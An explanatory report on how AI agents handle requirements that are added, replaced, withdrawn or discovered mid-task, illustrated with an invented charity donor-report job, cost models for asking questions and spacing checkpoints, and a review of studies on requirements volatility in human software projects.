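# Requirements that change or emerge while an AI agent is working

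## What it means for requirements to change during a task

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a company's files. People now give agents work that used to go to an employee or a contractor, such as writing a program, booking a trip or compiling a report from many records. The requester is the person or organisation that gives the work, and the requirements are what the finished work must do or respect for the requester to accept it. Requesters seldom state all the requirements at the start. They forget to mention some, change others, and discover still others only when they see a result. Meanwhile the agent keeps working, and by the time the requester speaks up it may have written a lot of code or sent emails based on the earlier instructions.

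The problem is older than AI. Requirements engineers, who work out what a software system should do, have long classified requirements by how likely they are to change. The University of St Andrews' *Enduring and volatile requirements*, a 2008 textbook page by Ian Sommerville, distinguishes stable requirements, such as a hospital system's need to deal with patients and doctors, from volatile ones, which change, for example, because government policy changes or because the customer comes to understand the system better as it is developed. An agent faces the same kinds of change, but it can do far more work between conversations with the requester than a human team would.

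### How an agent works through a long task

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes the work as a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it has finished or needs a person. In its example, an agent processes receipts from a business trip. The agent reads each photo, sorts the expense and submits it, and then the company's system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap. The agent does not know the cap or what other rules might apply, so it pauses to ask whether it should fetch the expense policy. The cap was in force all along and nobody had changed their mind, but the agent learned of the cap only when a step failed.

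A specification is a written statement of requirements for a builder to work from. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) holds that it should leave the builder needing no further knowledge of the world in which the system will operate. Few requests to agents come close to this. Most are underspecified, meaning that they leave out something that changes what the right result is, so the agent must either guess or ask the requester to clarify. Sometimes the agent writes the specification itself. An engineering post by Anthropic describes a system in which one agent expands a prompt of one to four sentences into a full product specification, a second builds the product, and a third tests the running result. The first agent turned a one-sentence request for a retro game maker into a list of sixteen features. Many of these were guesses about what the requester would like, which look the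 same as requirements once they are on the list.

An acceptance test is a check, usually automatic, that decides whether the work meets a requirement. The International Software Testing Qualifications Board's *Standard Glossary of Terms used in Software Testing* defines acceptance criteria as what a system must satisfy before a user, customer or other authorised party will accept it. An automatic test can only cover requirements that a person or agent has thought to write down.

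For the rest, there are checkpoints, planned points where the requester sees the work so far and can redirect it. A checkpoint can come very early, as in the "Plan Mode" of Anthropic's coding agent, where the user reads, edits and approves the whole plan before the agent does anything.

### Six changes in one job

Take an invented but ordinary case. The manager of a small charity asks an agent to build a tool that turns the charity's spreadsheet of donations into yearly reports for its donors. Her request contains four requirements:

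- g1: one report per donor, listing that donor's gifts and their total
- g2: the reports cover the calendar year
- g3: each report carries the donor's postal address
- g4: the tool also produces a summary list of donors for the trustees

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Minds*, supply a convenient notation. They treat a task as a finite set G of separate goals in ordinary language, and they allow three edits to it:

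- Add(g): G becomes G ∪ {g}, the old set with g included
- Delete(g): G becomes G ∖ {g}, the old set with g taken out
- Replace(g, g′): G becomes (G ∖ {g}) ∪ {g′}, with g out and g′ in its place

The requirements in G after the latest edit are the active ones, and the agent should deliver work that satisfies exactly those. At the charity, G starts as {g1, g2, g3, g4} and then this happens:

| Event | Kind of change | Edit |
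|---|---|---|
| The manager mentions that donors who asked for anonymity must not appear by name in the trustees' list. The charity has had this rule for years. | Late-disclosed requirement | Add(g5) |
| She opens a draft report, a table of dates and amounts, and finds that it reads like a bill. She now wants the gifts grouped by the project they paid for. | Emergent requirement | Add(g6) |
| She and the treasurer decide that the reports should match the accounts, which run from April to March. | Replacement | Replace(g2, g2′) |
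| The reports will go out by email, so she drops the postal address. | Withdrawal | Delete(g3) |
| The agent finds that some rows are promises of money that never arrived. The manager decides that only money received should count. | Change forced by a fact | Replace(g1, g1′) |
| With the tool finished, she asks for thank-you emails to first-time donors. | Task switch | A new set that shares some items with the old one |

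The manager makes or approves all of these changes and has the authority to do so. This distinguishes them from goal drift, in which an agent departs from its assigned goal without authorization, and from scope creep, in which the work grows without anyone deciding that it should.

The anonymity rule requires the agent to recheck work it did before it knew the rule. How much trouble this causes depends on when the agent learns of the rule. *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints*, a 2026 paper on testing agents with varied user behaviour, uses the term "late caveat" for the awkward case in which the user mentions an existing condition just as the agent is about to confirm or execute a finished plan. The agent then has to hold the pending action, revise the plan and recheck whatever the condition affects.

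To group the report by project, the agent can keep its arithmetic and change the layout. It should also expect further changes, because the manager has never seen a report grouped by project either and is partly guessing what she will like. The agent should show her the next version before producing nine hundred of them.

Replacing the calendar year with the April-to-March year is a bigger edit than it looks, because the old year is also in the totals, the page headings and the file names, and perhaps in an acceptance test that expects the last gift to fall in December. That test will now fail correct reports. A stale requirement is one that the requester has replaced or withdrawn but that still affects the agent's work, and the agent has to find every place where it does.

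The effects of withdrawing a requirement are harder to see. Suppose the agent had skipped forty donors because the spreadsheet held no address for them. If the address line were then deleted from the template, those donors still wouldn't get a report, even though the reason for skipping them was gone. Zhang and Cao's group describe how a dropped requirement may already have led to plans and intermediate conclusions, which can remain after it is dropped because they look consistent with everything around them.

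The unpaid promises differ because the trigger is a fact about the world. University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course page that condenses definitions by Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, separates a requirement, which expresses what the customer desires, from a domain assumption, which describes how things are regardless of what the customer desires. The manager's request rested on the false assumption that every row was a gift received. She still wants an honest account of what each donor gave, but g1 as she worded it no longer delivers one. The agent can count the promises by itself, but the manager has to decide whether they belong in the report. Anthropic regards telling apart the gaps an agent can fill itself and those a person must settle as one of the harder unsolved problems in building agents.

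Sometimes the requester anticipates such a fact and gives a rule for it. *DynaRev* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls this a conditional override and gives the example of a traveller who wants a daytime flight but will accept an overnight one if daytime flights cost over $150 more. The charity's manager might likewise ask for grouping by month if too many gifts have no project recorded. She will send no further message, so the agent has to look at the data to learn which of the two requirements applies.

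The last event changes the task itself. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) models a request as a function (find a restaurant) with arguments (the city, the cuisine). In a switch, the function changes while shared arguments keep their values. When the manager moves from the reports to the emails, who counts as a first-time donor still depends on the April-to-March year and on money received, but the page layout no longer matters. The anonymity rule seems irrelevant too, but it becomes relevant if someone suggests copying in the trustees. An agent that starts afresh loses decisions the manager thinks she has already made, and one that carries everything over will apply rules she meant only for the reports.

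### Late-disclosed and emergent requirements

In the notation, the anonymity rule and the grouping by project are both Add edits. They would also look much the same in a transcript, since both arrive as a message like "one more thing". They differ in what the manager could have answered beforehand. If the agent had asked at the start whether anyone's name had to stay out of the trustees' list, she would have given the rule, but if it had asked how to arrange the gifts, she would have said "by date", because that was what she wanted then.

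One working test is whether the requester would have given the same answer if asked a well-aimed question before work began. If so, the requirement is late-disclosed. If they would honestly have answered differently or said "I don't know", it is emergent.

A requester can disclose a requirement late without being careless. *Unknown knowns* (2011), the abstract of a conference panel on tacit knowledge, lists four reasons customers withhold what they know: they keep it back on purpose for some advantage, they leave it out by accident because they do not see its value, they try but cannot put it into words, or they do not realise that they know it. Kansas State University's *Discovering Requirements* illustrates the last with medical staff, who think of volume in cubic centimetres and would never think to say so. Requirements withheld for any of these reasons count as late-disclosed, because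 the requester held them from the start. But a well-aimed question can be hard to ask, since an agent that knows nothing about hospitals has little reason to ask about units.

*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful account of emergent requirements. It models a user who, at each turn of a conversation, has a set of formed intents and a surrounding set of possible refinements that they have not formed but would adopt if they saw them. The user can put only the formed intents into words. For example, someone who wants a poem with a pet in it but has not yet thought of a cat cannot answer "what type of pet?". In this model, either a draft with a cat in it or a question that explicitly suggests a cat would help them form that intent. An agent therefore does not always need to build something to bring out an emergent requirement, but it does need to offer something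 specific for the user to react to.

Kim and colleagues explicitly assume that the user already leans towards the refinements and never abandons one after discovering it. Real requesters may have no such leaning, or may change their minds later. If the first draft had grouped the gifts by month, with a neat chart, the charity's manager might have been content and never thought of projects. The agent would then have helped determine what she wanted.

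The boundary is also blurred in practice. *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (Weber, Zimmermann and Franceschetti, 2026) places requirements on a spectrum from the knowable, which people can specify in advance, to the discoverable, which become apparent only in a running version. In an example that resembles the donor report, a lecturer building an exam-grading tool with an AI assistant specified a student report with a checkbox for each grading criterion. The assistant built exactly that and it passed its tests, but it was wrong because students needed feedback they could read. The lecturer might have said so if someone had asked her what the report was for, in which case the requirement was late-disclosed, but there is no way to check that now.

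The field's terms do not reliably distinguish new requirements from ones that people already held. *GitHarness* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses "elicitation" for emergent requirements, which are new ones inspired by results, while Kim and colleagues use the same word for drawing out intents that people already hold. *RepoMAS* (2026), which covers agents that work from incomplete requests, uses "latent" for requirements that come to light during execution or final checking, whether or not anyone held them before.

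This distinction determines what an experiment can show. Many experiments on agents replace the requester with a simulated user, which is a language model or script. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) describes this user's role as setting goals, providing context and reacting to what the system does. Experimenters use simulated users because recruiting real people for every evaluation is costly and makes comparisons hard to repeat, as *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) points out. But they commonly write the complete goal first and have the simulated user reveal it in pieces. Tack and colleagues state that the underlying intent is fixed when their user reveals a detail. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) requires the first request and the later messages together to mean the same as the original task,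 so even what it calls an "addition" is a late disclosure. Because the goal is already complete, such a user can always answer a good question about it, which the charity's manager could not have done when looking at her first draft.

### Why late changes are expensive

If the reporting year changes from the calendar year to April-to-March before the agent has built anything, only one line of the specification has to change. After that, somebody has to go through the existing work and decide, as Yang and colleagues frame it, what to preserve, what to discard and what to recompute. For the charity, the agent keeps the code that reads the spreadsheet, discards the December test and recalculates every total. Keeping too much would leave stale content in the reports, while starting again from nothing would take time and money to redo work that was right, and might break some of it. Between people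 under contract, a change order (a written and approved amendment) would also settle how the rework affects the price and the deadline.

Saved copies of earlier work make this easier, since the agent can return to the last version that fits the new requirements and continue from there. (Engineers often call these copies checkpoints too, though no requester looks at them.) But a saved copy covers only the agent's own workspace. Zou and colleagues stress that an agent's actions on websites make lasting changes, and sending email does too. If the agent has already sent the trustees' list with the anonymous donors' names on it, it can send a corrected list and an apology, but the trustees will still have read the names.

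### The two questions

Delegating work whose requirements may change raises two questions. The first is how the agent should handle a change: whether to apply it immediately or query it, how much of the finished work to revise, and when something the agent itself discovers is serious enough to stop and ask. The second, which is at least as much the requester's to answer as the agent's, is when it is better to write a full specification before work starts and when to let the agent begin from a rough one and check the work repeatedly.

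In the charity's job, a few more minutes on the specification, or one good question, would have caught the anonymity rule before it could do any harm. But the manager needed to see a draft before she thought of grouping by project, and she might have written specifications all week without thinking of it. Each checkpoint takes her time, though, and may hold up the agent, and if she has to inspect every step, she saves very little by handing the job over.

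## Theory: why requirements emerge, and when a check is worth its cost

Software engineers have argued for over fifty years about whether people can state all their requirements before work starts. They have often confused the claim that nobody can do this with the weaker claim that doing it takes more effort than it saves. The difference matters a good deal for delegation, because an agent that can think of a hundred sensible questions in a minute may greatly reduce the effort of specification, but asking questions can't uncover a requirement that doesn't exist yet.

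### Requirements that more work could have found

Royce's *Managing the Development of Large Software Systems* (1970) set out the sequence that engineers later called the waterfall: system requirements, software requirements, analysis, program design, coding, testing, operations. Royce had spent years on software for planning spacecraft missions, and he thought that this sequence, followed as drawn, "is risky and invites failure". Testing comes late, and only testing shows how much time and storage the program uses. If the program breaks a limit at that point, fixing it may mean changing the requirements, and the project can overrun its schedule or budget by up to 100 percent.

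Readers still disagree about what exactly Royce was condemning. *Who's Afraid of The Big Bad Waterfall?*, a book chapter that examines his wording closely, applies his warning to a version with no feedback between stages, and his approval ("fundamentally sound") to a version in which each stage can send work back to an adjacent one. That reading is doubtful, because Royce gives the warning just after describing feedback between adjacent stages, and in the caption to a later diagram he complains that redesign never stays between adjacent stages.

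Royce kept the stages and added a preliminary design before analysis, heavy documentation, planned testing, formal involvement of the customer, and a pilot version. In a 30-month project he would give ten months to the pilot, a miniature of the whole job, so that the customer receives the second version. He granted that every addition costs money, but recovering from failure had cost far more. His argument is about cost, since the limits on time and storage were there from the start and the team had no cheaper way to learn of them than to build something.

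Brooks (1986), in *No Silver Bullet*, argues that a client, even working with an engineer, cannot specify a modern software product completely and correctly "before having built and tried some versions" of it. He reasons that clients usually do not know which questions need answers, have almost never thought about the problem in enough detail, and struggle to imagine how software will behave. These reasons show that full specification is very hard, but not that it is impossible. Brooks had managed IBM's OS/360 operating system, which Carroll (1997), in *Human-Computer Interaction*, counts among the most scrupulously planned software projects of its era, and the experience led him to advise designers to plan to throw one version away. He also blamed many troubles in software purchasing on the belief that a buyer can specify a system, collect bids and have it built. Economists' theory of incomplete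 contracts starts from a similar difficulty.

Brooks had a stronger argument when he separated deciding what a program should do from expressing it in code. If writing the code takes half the effort, removing all of that effort only doubles productivity. Agents now write much of the code, so deciding what it should do takes up a larger share of the remaining work.

Parnas and Clements, in *A Rational Design Process* (1986), list seven reasons why nobody derives a program from complete requirements, and the reasons differ a lot in strength. Human error, attachment to favourite ideas and pressure to reuse old software would spoil a design even if the requirements were perfect. People cannot take in all the details at once, but this may limit agents less. Other details emerge only during building, as with Royce's limits. The first reason on the list is that customers do not know exactly what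 they want and cannot tell the builder everything they do know. Requirements the customer did not know are what this report calls emergent, and those the customer knew but had not told the builder are late-disclosed.

Parnas and Clements still wanted designers to attempt the full document, because looking for facts before coding reduces backtracking even when the search falls short. Designers should mark any missing information in the document. The charity's specification could include the line "arrangement of gifts: undecided, show a draft", so that nobody would mistake the agent's guess for a requirement. After a change, Parnas and Clements would rewrite every affected document as though the new decision had been the original one. That is a good way to remove stale requirements, as long as someone keeps a separate record of who approved the change.

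William Swartout and Robert Balzer's *On the inevitable intertwining of specification and implementation* (1982) argues against requiring engineers to finish a specification before they start building. The technology they choose may impose a limit. A programmer who stores a growing pile of items in a fixed-size table has capped the pile, whatever the specification said. The technology may also make an extra feature easy to add. If a ready-made search routine already handles wildcards, the specification may as well include them. The charity's email service might reject large attachments and so force shorter reports. The manager could have looked up every such limit in advance only if she had known which tools the agent would use, and choosing tools is part of building. A specification detailed enough not to need these changes would already contain much of the implementation, so writing it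 first would save little work.

### Requirements that do not exist yet

Parnas and Clements also point out that all but the most trivial projects change for external reasons. If the tax office decides in March that donation receipts must show a new item, no interview in January could have uncovered that requirement. A specification can at most name the areas where change is likely. Parnas and Clements recommend doing this because nobody can make everything equally easy to change.

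The finished work can also produce new requirements. Carroll calls this the task-artifact cycle. People's tasks set the requirements for a tool, and using the tool then changes their tasks. For example, donors who receive a report arranged by project may start writing back about the projects, and then the manager needs somewhere to keep the letters. Questions at the start could not have uncovered that requirement because it did not exist yet. This argument shows only that requirements that come from use are impossible to collect in advance, and many of agents' jobs end before anyone has used the result for long.

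Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber made a broader claim about public planning in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973). They called problems such as poverty "wicked". A planner can't say what information such a problem calls for without already having solutions in mind. There is no definite point at which the problem is solved, and people judge answers as better or worse rather than true or false. If this is right, nobody can fully state a wicked problem before working on it. Few delegated jobs are wicked in this sense. The arithmetic in the donor report is right or wrong, and a manager can declare the report finished. Rittel and Webber also held that every attempt at a wicked problem has consequences that nobody can undo, which makes their paper awkward to cite in favour of trying out drafts. *Beyond Intelligent Interfaces* (1992) makes the milder argument that designers had no basis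 for assuming people come to an information system with a precisely described task, since describing the task precisely is often the hardest part.

Psychologists have gone further and asked whether people have settled preferences at all. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) reviews experiments in which people's answers changed with how they were asked. In one, which he ran with Sarah Lichtenstein in a Las Vegas casino, players chose between two bets and also named the lowest price at which they would sell each. The safer bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and one chance of losing 24. The long shot gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and ten of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average, and players chose them about equally often. Yet about 88% of players put the higher price on the long shot, including 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet.

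The economists David Grether and Charles Plott set out to discredit this result but replicated it. In a later experiment, 40 to 50% of responses showed the reversal, and Slovic and his colleagues traced nine-tenths of those cases to the switch between choosing and pricing, and only a tenth to circular preferences. People seem to pay more attention to the sums of money when naming a price and to the odds when choosing. John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson similarly concluded that, in decisions generally, people with no stored preference construct one from whatever is in front of them.

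These results complicate the test of whether a requester would have given the same answer before work began, because her answer may depend on how the agent words the question. But the experimenters picked bets of equal average value, so players had little reason to favour either, whereas the charity has good reason to want its anonymity rule. The reversals also disappeared in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Drafts give a requester some of the repetition and feedback, though not the penalties. Where she has no settled view, even a complete specification cannot state what she will want, because she has not yet formed a preference. This applies to only some of her requirements.

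### How much emergence is poor questioning

A sceptic can reply that many requirements seem to emerge only because the client was interviewed badly. Brooks reports that clients don't know which questions need answers, and on this view they need an interviewer who does.

Carroll describes a case that supports the sceptic. The industrial designer Henry Dreyfuss, working on aircraft interiors for Lockheed, had two associates fly back and forth across the United States on commercial flights. They found that needlessly novel water taps confused passengers, and that people wanted to think of their seats as armchairs. Dreyfuss also had a mock-up built in a Manhattan warehouse, where a full flight of hired passengers spent ten hours eating meals, stowing luggage and using the lavatories. The mock-up settled details such as seating, storage space and lavatory door latches. Without the flights, the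 problem with the taps might well have emerged in the warehouse instead, and people would have credited the prototype with a discovery that could have been made by observing passengers on ordinary flights.

Berry and Wing (1984) give another reason to be careful when drawing conclusions from prototypes. Teams have produced good software by writing either a specification or a prototype first and then implementing it. In both cases, the implementation is the second time the team has thought carefully through the problem, and Berry and Wing hypothesize that this second pass may matter more than the method. If so, a successful prototype is no evidence that a written specification would have missed the requirements. Experiments that compare prototyping teams with specifying teams are the natural way to test this hypothesis.

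The sceptic has a good answer to Brooks, but not to the cases of the tax office and the donors' letters. The grouping by project is harder to classify. Someone who had worked with charities might have asked whether donors should see what their money paid for, and the manager would probably have said yes, but we couldn't tell from her answer whether she already wanted this or the question made her want it. Still, language models have learned a great deal about how charities write to their donors, so an agent should be able to ask many of the questions an experienced interviewer would. Some requirements that used to need a draft could then come out in the opening conversation, though the manager would have to spend time answering.

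### What an answer is worth

Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) gives the standard way to calculate what an answer is worth. It is worth at most the expected result of acting after hearing it minus the expected result of acting now. If no possible answer would change the decision, asking is worth nothing.

Suppose the agent must choose a reporting year for the charity. It estimates an 80% chance that the calendar year is right and a 20% chance that April-to-March is. A wrong choice costs $120 in rework. Asking the manager costs $10 in delay and her time, and it costs $14 to prepare two sample pages for her to compare. These figures are invented.

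| What the agent does | Chance of a wrong year | Expected rework | Cost of asking or showing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses the calendar year | 20% | $24.00 | $0 | $24.00 |
| Asks, and the answer is always right | 0% | $0 | $10 | $10.00 |
| Asks, and the answer is right 90% of the time | 10% | $12.00 | $10 | $22.00 |
| Asks, and the answer is right 80% of the time | 20% | $24.00 | $10 | $34.00 |
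| Shows sample pages, and the answer is right 98% of the time | 2% | $2.40 | $14 | $16.40 |

If the answer will be fully reliable, the agent should ask whenever the chance of error times the cost of error exceeds the cost of asking. Here the threshold is a 10/120, or about 8%, chance of error. An answer that is right only 80% of the time has no value, because even if the manager says "April to March", the agent still has a 50% chance of being wrong. Her answers are often unreliable in this way when she has no settled view, and showing her something can then lower the total cost, even though it costs more than asking.

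The calculation depends on the agent's estimate of its uncertainty. If it thinks the chance of error is 2% when it is really 20%, it will calculate an expected loss of $2.40 and carry on without asking. An answer can only prevent rework that the agent has not yet caused, so the same question tends to lose value as work goes on. Experimenters have measured how quickly this happens.

### How often to check

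An agent asks only about what it knows is doubtful, but checkpoints can also catch a misdirection it does not suspect. A misdirection is any point after which the agent is working towards something the requester would not accept, either because it misread her or because she changed her mind. A simple model, not based on measurements, illustrates what the spacing of checkpoints depends on.

Let a check cost c and the agent's work cost w per hour. Misdirections arrive at random at an average rate of r per hour, and the requester finds each of them at the next check. With T hours between checks, the checks cost c/T per hour. A misdirection arrives on average halfway through an interval, so it wastes T/2 hours of work, worth wT/2. With r of them per hour, the total cost per hour is

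C(T) = c/T + rwT/2

The slope of this curve is −c/T² + rw/2. Setting it to zero gives the cheapest spacing:

T = √(2c/(rw))

In 1974, John Young published a rule of the same form for how often to save the state of a long computation in case the machine fails. He set the interval between saves to the square root of 2 × the time a save takes × the average time between failures. The average loss is half an interval of work in both cases, because a crash destroys the work done since the last save and a misdirection spoils the work done until the next check.

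Say a check takes twenty minutes of the manager's time at $48 an hour, so c is $16. The agent's work costs $40 an hour, and a misdirection occurs once every 20 hours, so r is 0.05. The formula gives T = √(32/2) = 4 hours.

| Hours between checks | Checks, per hour | Wasted work, per hour | Total, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $16 | $1 | $17 |
| 2 | $8 | $2 | $10 |
| 4 | $4 | $4 | $8 |
| 8 | $2 | $8 | $10 |
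| 16 | $1 | $16 | $17 |

Checking twice or half as often as the formula recommends adds only a quarter to the cost, so rough estimates of c, w and r are good enough.

If the agent's work falls to $10 an hour, T doubles to 8 hours, because wasted work matters less compared with the manager's time. If the agent instead becomes four times as fast at the old price of $40 an hour, and misdirections occur in proportion to the work done, r rises to 0.2 per hour and T falls to 2 hours. The manager hears from the agent twice as often by the clock, but each check covers what used to be eight hours of work, so she makes half as many checks over the whole job. Larger batches also take longer to read. If reading time grows in proportion to the work, it adds the same amount to every hour however far apart the checks are, so only the fixed part of a check, such as breaking off other work and remembering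 what the job was about, affects T.

The model assumes misdirections are rare enough that two seldom fall in the same interval. It fails more seriously when an action is irreversible, such as emailing the trustees the anonymous donors' names, because even a prompt check afterwards comes too late. Such an action needs its own check just beforehand, and the rule for questions applies. With a 2% chance of a mistake that would cost $5,000, the expected loss is $100, so a $16 check is worthwhile if it reliably catches the mistake.

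Reviewers also miss things. If each check catches a given misdirection with probability d, the average waste rises from T/2 to T(1/d − 1/2) hours. At d = 0.5, the best spacing in the example shrinks from 4 hours to about 2.3, and the cost rises from $8 an hour to nearly $14. The model therefore implies that a poor reviewer should check more often, but a manager who has to approve something every two hours may start approving without reading, which lowers d further, and the extra checks then achieve very little. There are also some errors she can't detect from the page, however often she checks.

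The formula also treats every change as coming from outside the work, but a check can cause one. When the manager opened the draft and asked for the gifts by project, the check caused rework and also led to a better report. If b is the average rework that a check causes, minus what the resulting improvement is worth to her, then c + b replaces c in the formula. If checks mostly prompt passing ideas that she would never have missed, b is positive and checks should be rarer. If what she discovers is worth more than the check and the rework together, c + b is negative and the formula gives no answer, because each extra check is worthwhile until the discoveries run out.

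Discoveries of this kind also take less work to act on when little has been built on the old idea, so evenly spaced checks are probably wrong for a job like the charity's. With Royce's pilot, people would have seen a trial version ten months into a thirty-month project. An agent can show the manager a single donor's report within minutes, before it has built anything that her reaction could force it to redo.

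## Records of human software projects: how much requirements change, why, and at what cost

The formula for spacing checkpoints uses the rate at which work goes astray. The rate in the charity example, once every 20 hours, was only an illustration. The longest records of real rates come from software projects run by people. Researchers call the rate at which people add, change or remove requirements during a project "requirements volatility", and their figures depend heavily on how they measure it.

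### How researchers measure volatility

After the customer and developers approve a specification as the baseline, anyone who wants a change files a change request. The most direct way to measure how much requirements change is to divide the number of these changes by the number of requirements. Another way is to measure the product's size at the end of the requirements stage and again at delivery, then divide the growth by the number of months in between. The easiest way is to ask managers how much the requirements changed.

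These can give very different results for the same job. The charity's manager started with four requirements. Before she asked for the thank-you emails, she had added two, replaced two and withdrawn one.

| Measure | Result for the charity | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Changes divided by original requirements | 5/4, or 125% | Changes nobody wrote down, and how big each change was |
| Net growth | From 4 to 5 requirements, or 25% | Replacements, and additions that withdrawals cancel out |
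| Manager's rating from memory | Perhaps 2 out of 5 | Whatever she has forgotten or never thought of as a change |

In an industrial case study, Loconsole and Börstler (2005) found no correlation between people's impressions of requirements volatility and the recorded changes, so a result based on ratings may not hold for counted changes.

Counting requirement changes requires a baseline set of requirements, and agile teams, which plan in short cycles and expect requirements to change, may never fix one. Hakim, Sellami and Ben Abdallah (2020) note in *An in-Depth Requirements Change Evaluation Process using Functional and Structural Size Measures* that teams using Scrum, a common agile method, often evaluate a change by expert judgement. They propose measuring the size of the change instead. AI agents' tasks also tend to lack a baseline, since most start from a message that nobody confirmed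 was complete.

### Change requests at one company

In *Analysis of Requirements Volatility during Software Development Life Cycle* (2004), Nurmuliani, Zowghi and Fowell studied one release of a business product at a company they call GDS. A release had about eight million lines of code and involved about 180 developers, who followed a waterfall process. The researchers read the change request forms, checked them against the specifications and interviewed managers.

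Of the 78 change requests in the study, 42 concerned requirements. The paper is inconsistent about whether these requests cover the whole 16-month project or only its last six months. Five of the 42 combined different kinds of change. Of the other 37, 21 added a requirement, 8 deleted one and 8 modified one, mostly by rewording it for clarity.

Nurmuliani and colleagues report an overall requirements volatility of 6% and call it tolerable. This seems to be a monthly average, because the seven non-zero monthly rates they plot average 5.9%. Those rates add up to 41%, which seems much less tolerable, although some requirements may have changed more than once. Many of the changes came as people finished reviewing the specification in May 2002, when the monthly rate peaked at 16.85%. By October it had fallen below 1%.

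The researchers attribute the changes mainly to shifts in market demand, developers' growing understanding of the product, and the company's own goals and policies. In *Strategies for managing requirements creep*, Jones (1996) likewise says the root cause is attempting to automate work that people only partly understand, and that capricious clients are only sometimes to blame.

Of the 21 additions at GDS, only two were classified as missing requirements, while 17 were classified as design improvements, extra functionality or product strategy. The data are too thin to conclude that better questions at the start would have prevented very few additions. The forms contained little about the reasons for a change, so the researchers had to reconstruct many of them. A "design improvement" could easily be an existing requirement that a developer discovered only during design.

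### Growth from month to month

The best-known monthly rates come from Capers Jones, a consultant who collected data on thousands of projects. In a column for *IEEE Software*, Jones (1996) put the average rate of change at about 1% per calendar month. At that rate, more than a tenth of the product delivered by a 12-month project was not in the original requirements, and almost a third for a 36-month project. He had also seen a three-year project deliver about 289% more than its initial requirements.

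In *Conflict and Litigation Between Software Clients and Developers*, Jones (2000) measured the growth of requirements in function points, which an analyst calculates from a program's inputs, outputs, inquiries, files and interfaces. If a product measures 1,000 points when the requirements are complete and 1,120 at delivery a year later, it has grown by 1% a month. His average monthly growth rates ranged from 1.0% for software built under contract to 3.5% for commercial products, with what he called a high margin of error.

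This method can't detect a change that doesn't affect the software's size, such as a new layout for an existing report. Jones calls this churn, and in several lawsuits he estimated about twice as much churn as growth. Most of the charity's changes would be churn, so a function-point count would make her job look far more stable than it was.

*Software Requirements and the Ethics of Software Engineering* (Jones, 2011) gives a wider range, from under 1% to over 4% a month. The paper's detailed tables are output from Jones's own prediction software, not measurements. In one of them, a system of 10,000 function points gains another 2,000 before delivery. *Requirements Defects* (Ganssle, 2015), which discusses a later book by Jones, reports growth of 1% to 1.25% a month depending on size, with huge standard deviations.

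Jones's sample may also overrepresent troubled projects. Much of his evidence came from his firm's clients, and he compared management consultants to physicians, whom people call when something is wrong. His rates are good evidence that requirements on long projects keep growing after the specification is complete, but they are not a reliable way to estimate how fast requirements will grow on any particular project.

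### Which requirements change

If most changes fell on a few requirements, a requester could concentrate her questions and checkpoints on them. Holat and Tosun (2021), in *Predicting Requirements Volatility*, examined this using 22,771 requirements from three releases of safety-critical aircraft software at Aselsan, a Turkish defence company. Their set of records was much larger than the GDS study's. They counted requests to add or modify each requirement after reviewers had approved the specification, and left out deletions, which were rare.

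Forty-three percent of the requirements (9,848) had no change requests, and 38.6% had 80% of the requests. If the requests had fallen at random (a Poisson distribution) with the same average of 0.905 per requirement, about 40% of the requirements would have had none and about 41% would have had 80% of the requests. The actual pattern is close to this, so the totals give little reason to think that a small group of change-prone requirements accounted for most of the requests.

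Holat and Tosun had some success in predicting which requirements would change most. They gave statistical models information about each requirement's wording (such as its length and use of vague terms), its role in the project and its links to other requirements. The best model estimated each requirement's changes from those of the most similar requirements. It identified 63.2% of the highly volatile requirements, while picking the same number at random would have identified 38.6%.

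That is a useful improvement, though the test was rather easy. Holat and Tosun shuffled all three releases together before dividing the data, so the model was always trained on other requirements from the release it was predicting. The average number of requests per requirement varied from 0.53 in one release to 1.12 in another, and the model's inputs included each requirement's release. They also included the number of linked test cases, which a team may not have when it first writes a requirement, when a prediction would help most. Models that used the wording did well, but Holat and Tosun say they draw no causal conclusion. Rewriting a vague requirement might make it more stable, or the requirement might be vague because nobody has decided what they want.

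### Whether change makes projects late

Zowghi and Nurmuliani (2002), in *A Study of the Impact of Requirements Volatility on Software Project Performance*, sent a questionnaire to 430 companies in Australia. Of the 92 that replied, 40 did not develop software. At each of the other 52, an executive rated one recent project from memory. The projects took between one and 3,000 person-months of work.

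Projects with higher volatility scores were less likely to finish on time (a correlation of −0.41) or on budget (−0.31). Squaring these correlations shows that the score accounts for only about 17% of the variation in finishing on time and 10% in finishing on budget. Zowghi and Nurmuliani also mention that their earlier studies found no strong evidence that volatility directly affected productivity.

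The score is an odd measure of change. The researchers dropped items that did not fit statistically and kept five, of which only two are about change: whether requirements fluctuated late in the project, and how far the final ones differed from the first. The other three are about disagreement among stakeholders and the difficulty of serving different users. The survey is therefore partly evidence for a different, plausible claim, that projects run late when stakeholders disagree.

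Even a perfectly accurate score would not show whether changing requirements caused the delays. Poorly understood work may produce both. Delay also gives requirements more time to change. At 1% a month, a year's delay adds another 12%. And an executive whose project ran late may remember the requirements as unstable because that explains the delay. Zowghi and Nurmuliani tested whether project or company size explained the result and found no significant effect, but 52 projects are few for such a test, and a small project can still be hard.

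The same doubts apply to their findings about working practices. Volatility was lower where developers and users talked more often, where the team used a defined method to analyse requirements, and where the team inspected the requirements. It was higher where more user representatives took part, perhaps because they brought more conflicting wishes or because companies appointed more of them when they expected conflict.

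Judging a project only by time and budget also leaves out what the changes were meant to achieve. A team that refuses every change is more likely to finish on schedule, but it may deliver something its customer no longer wants.

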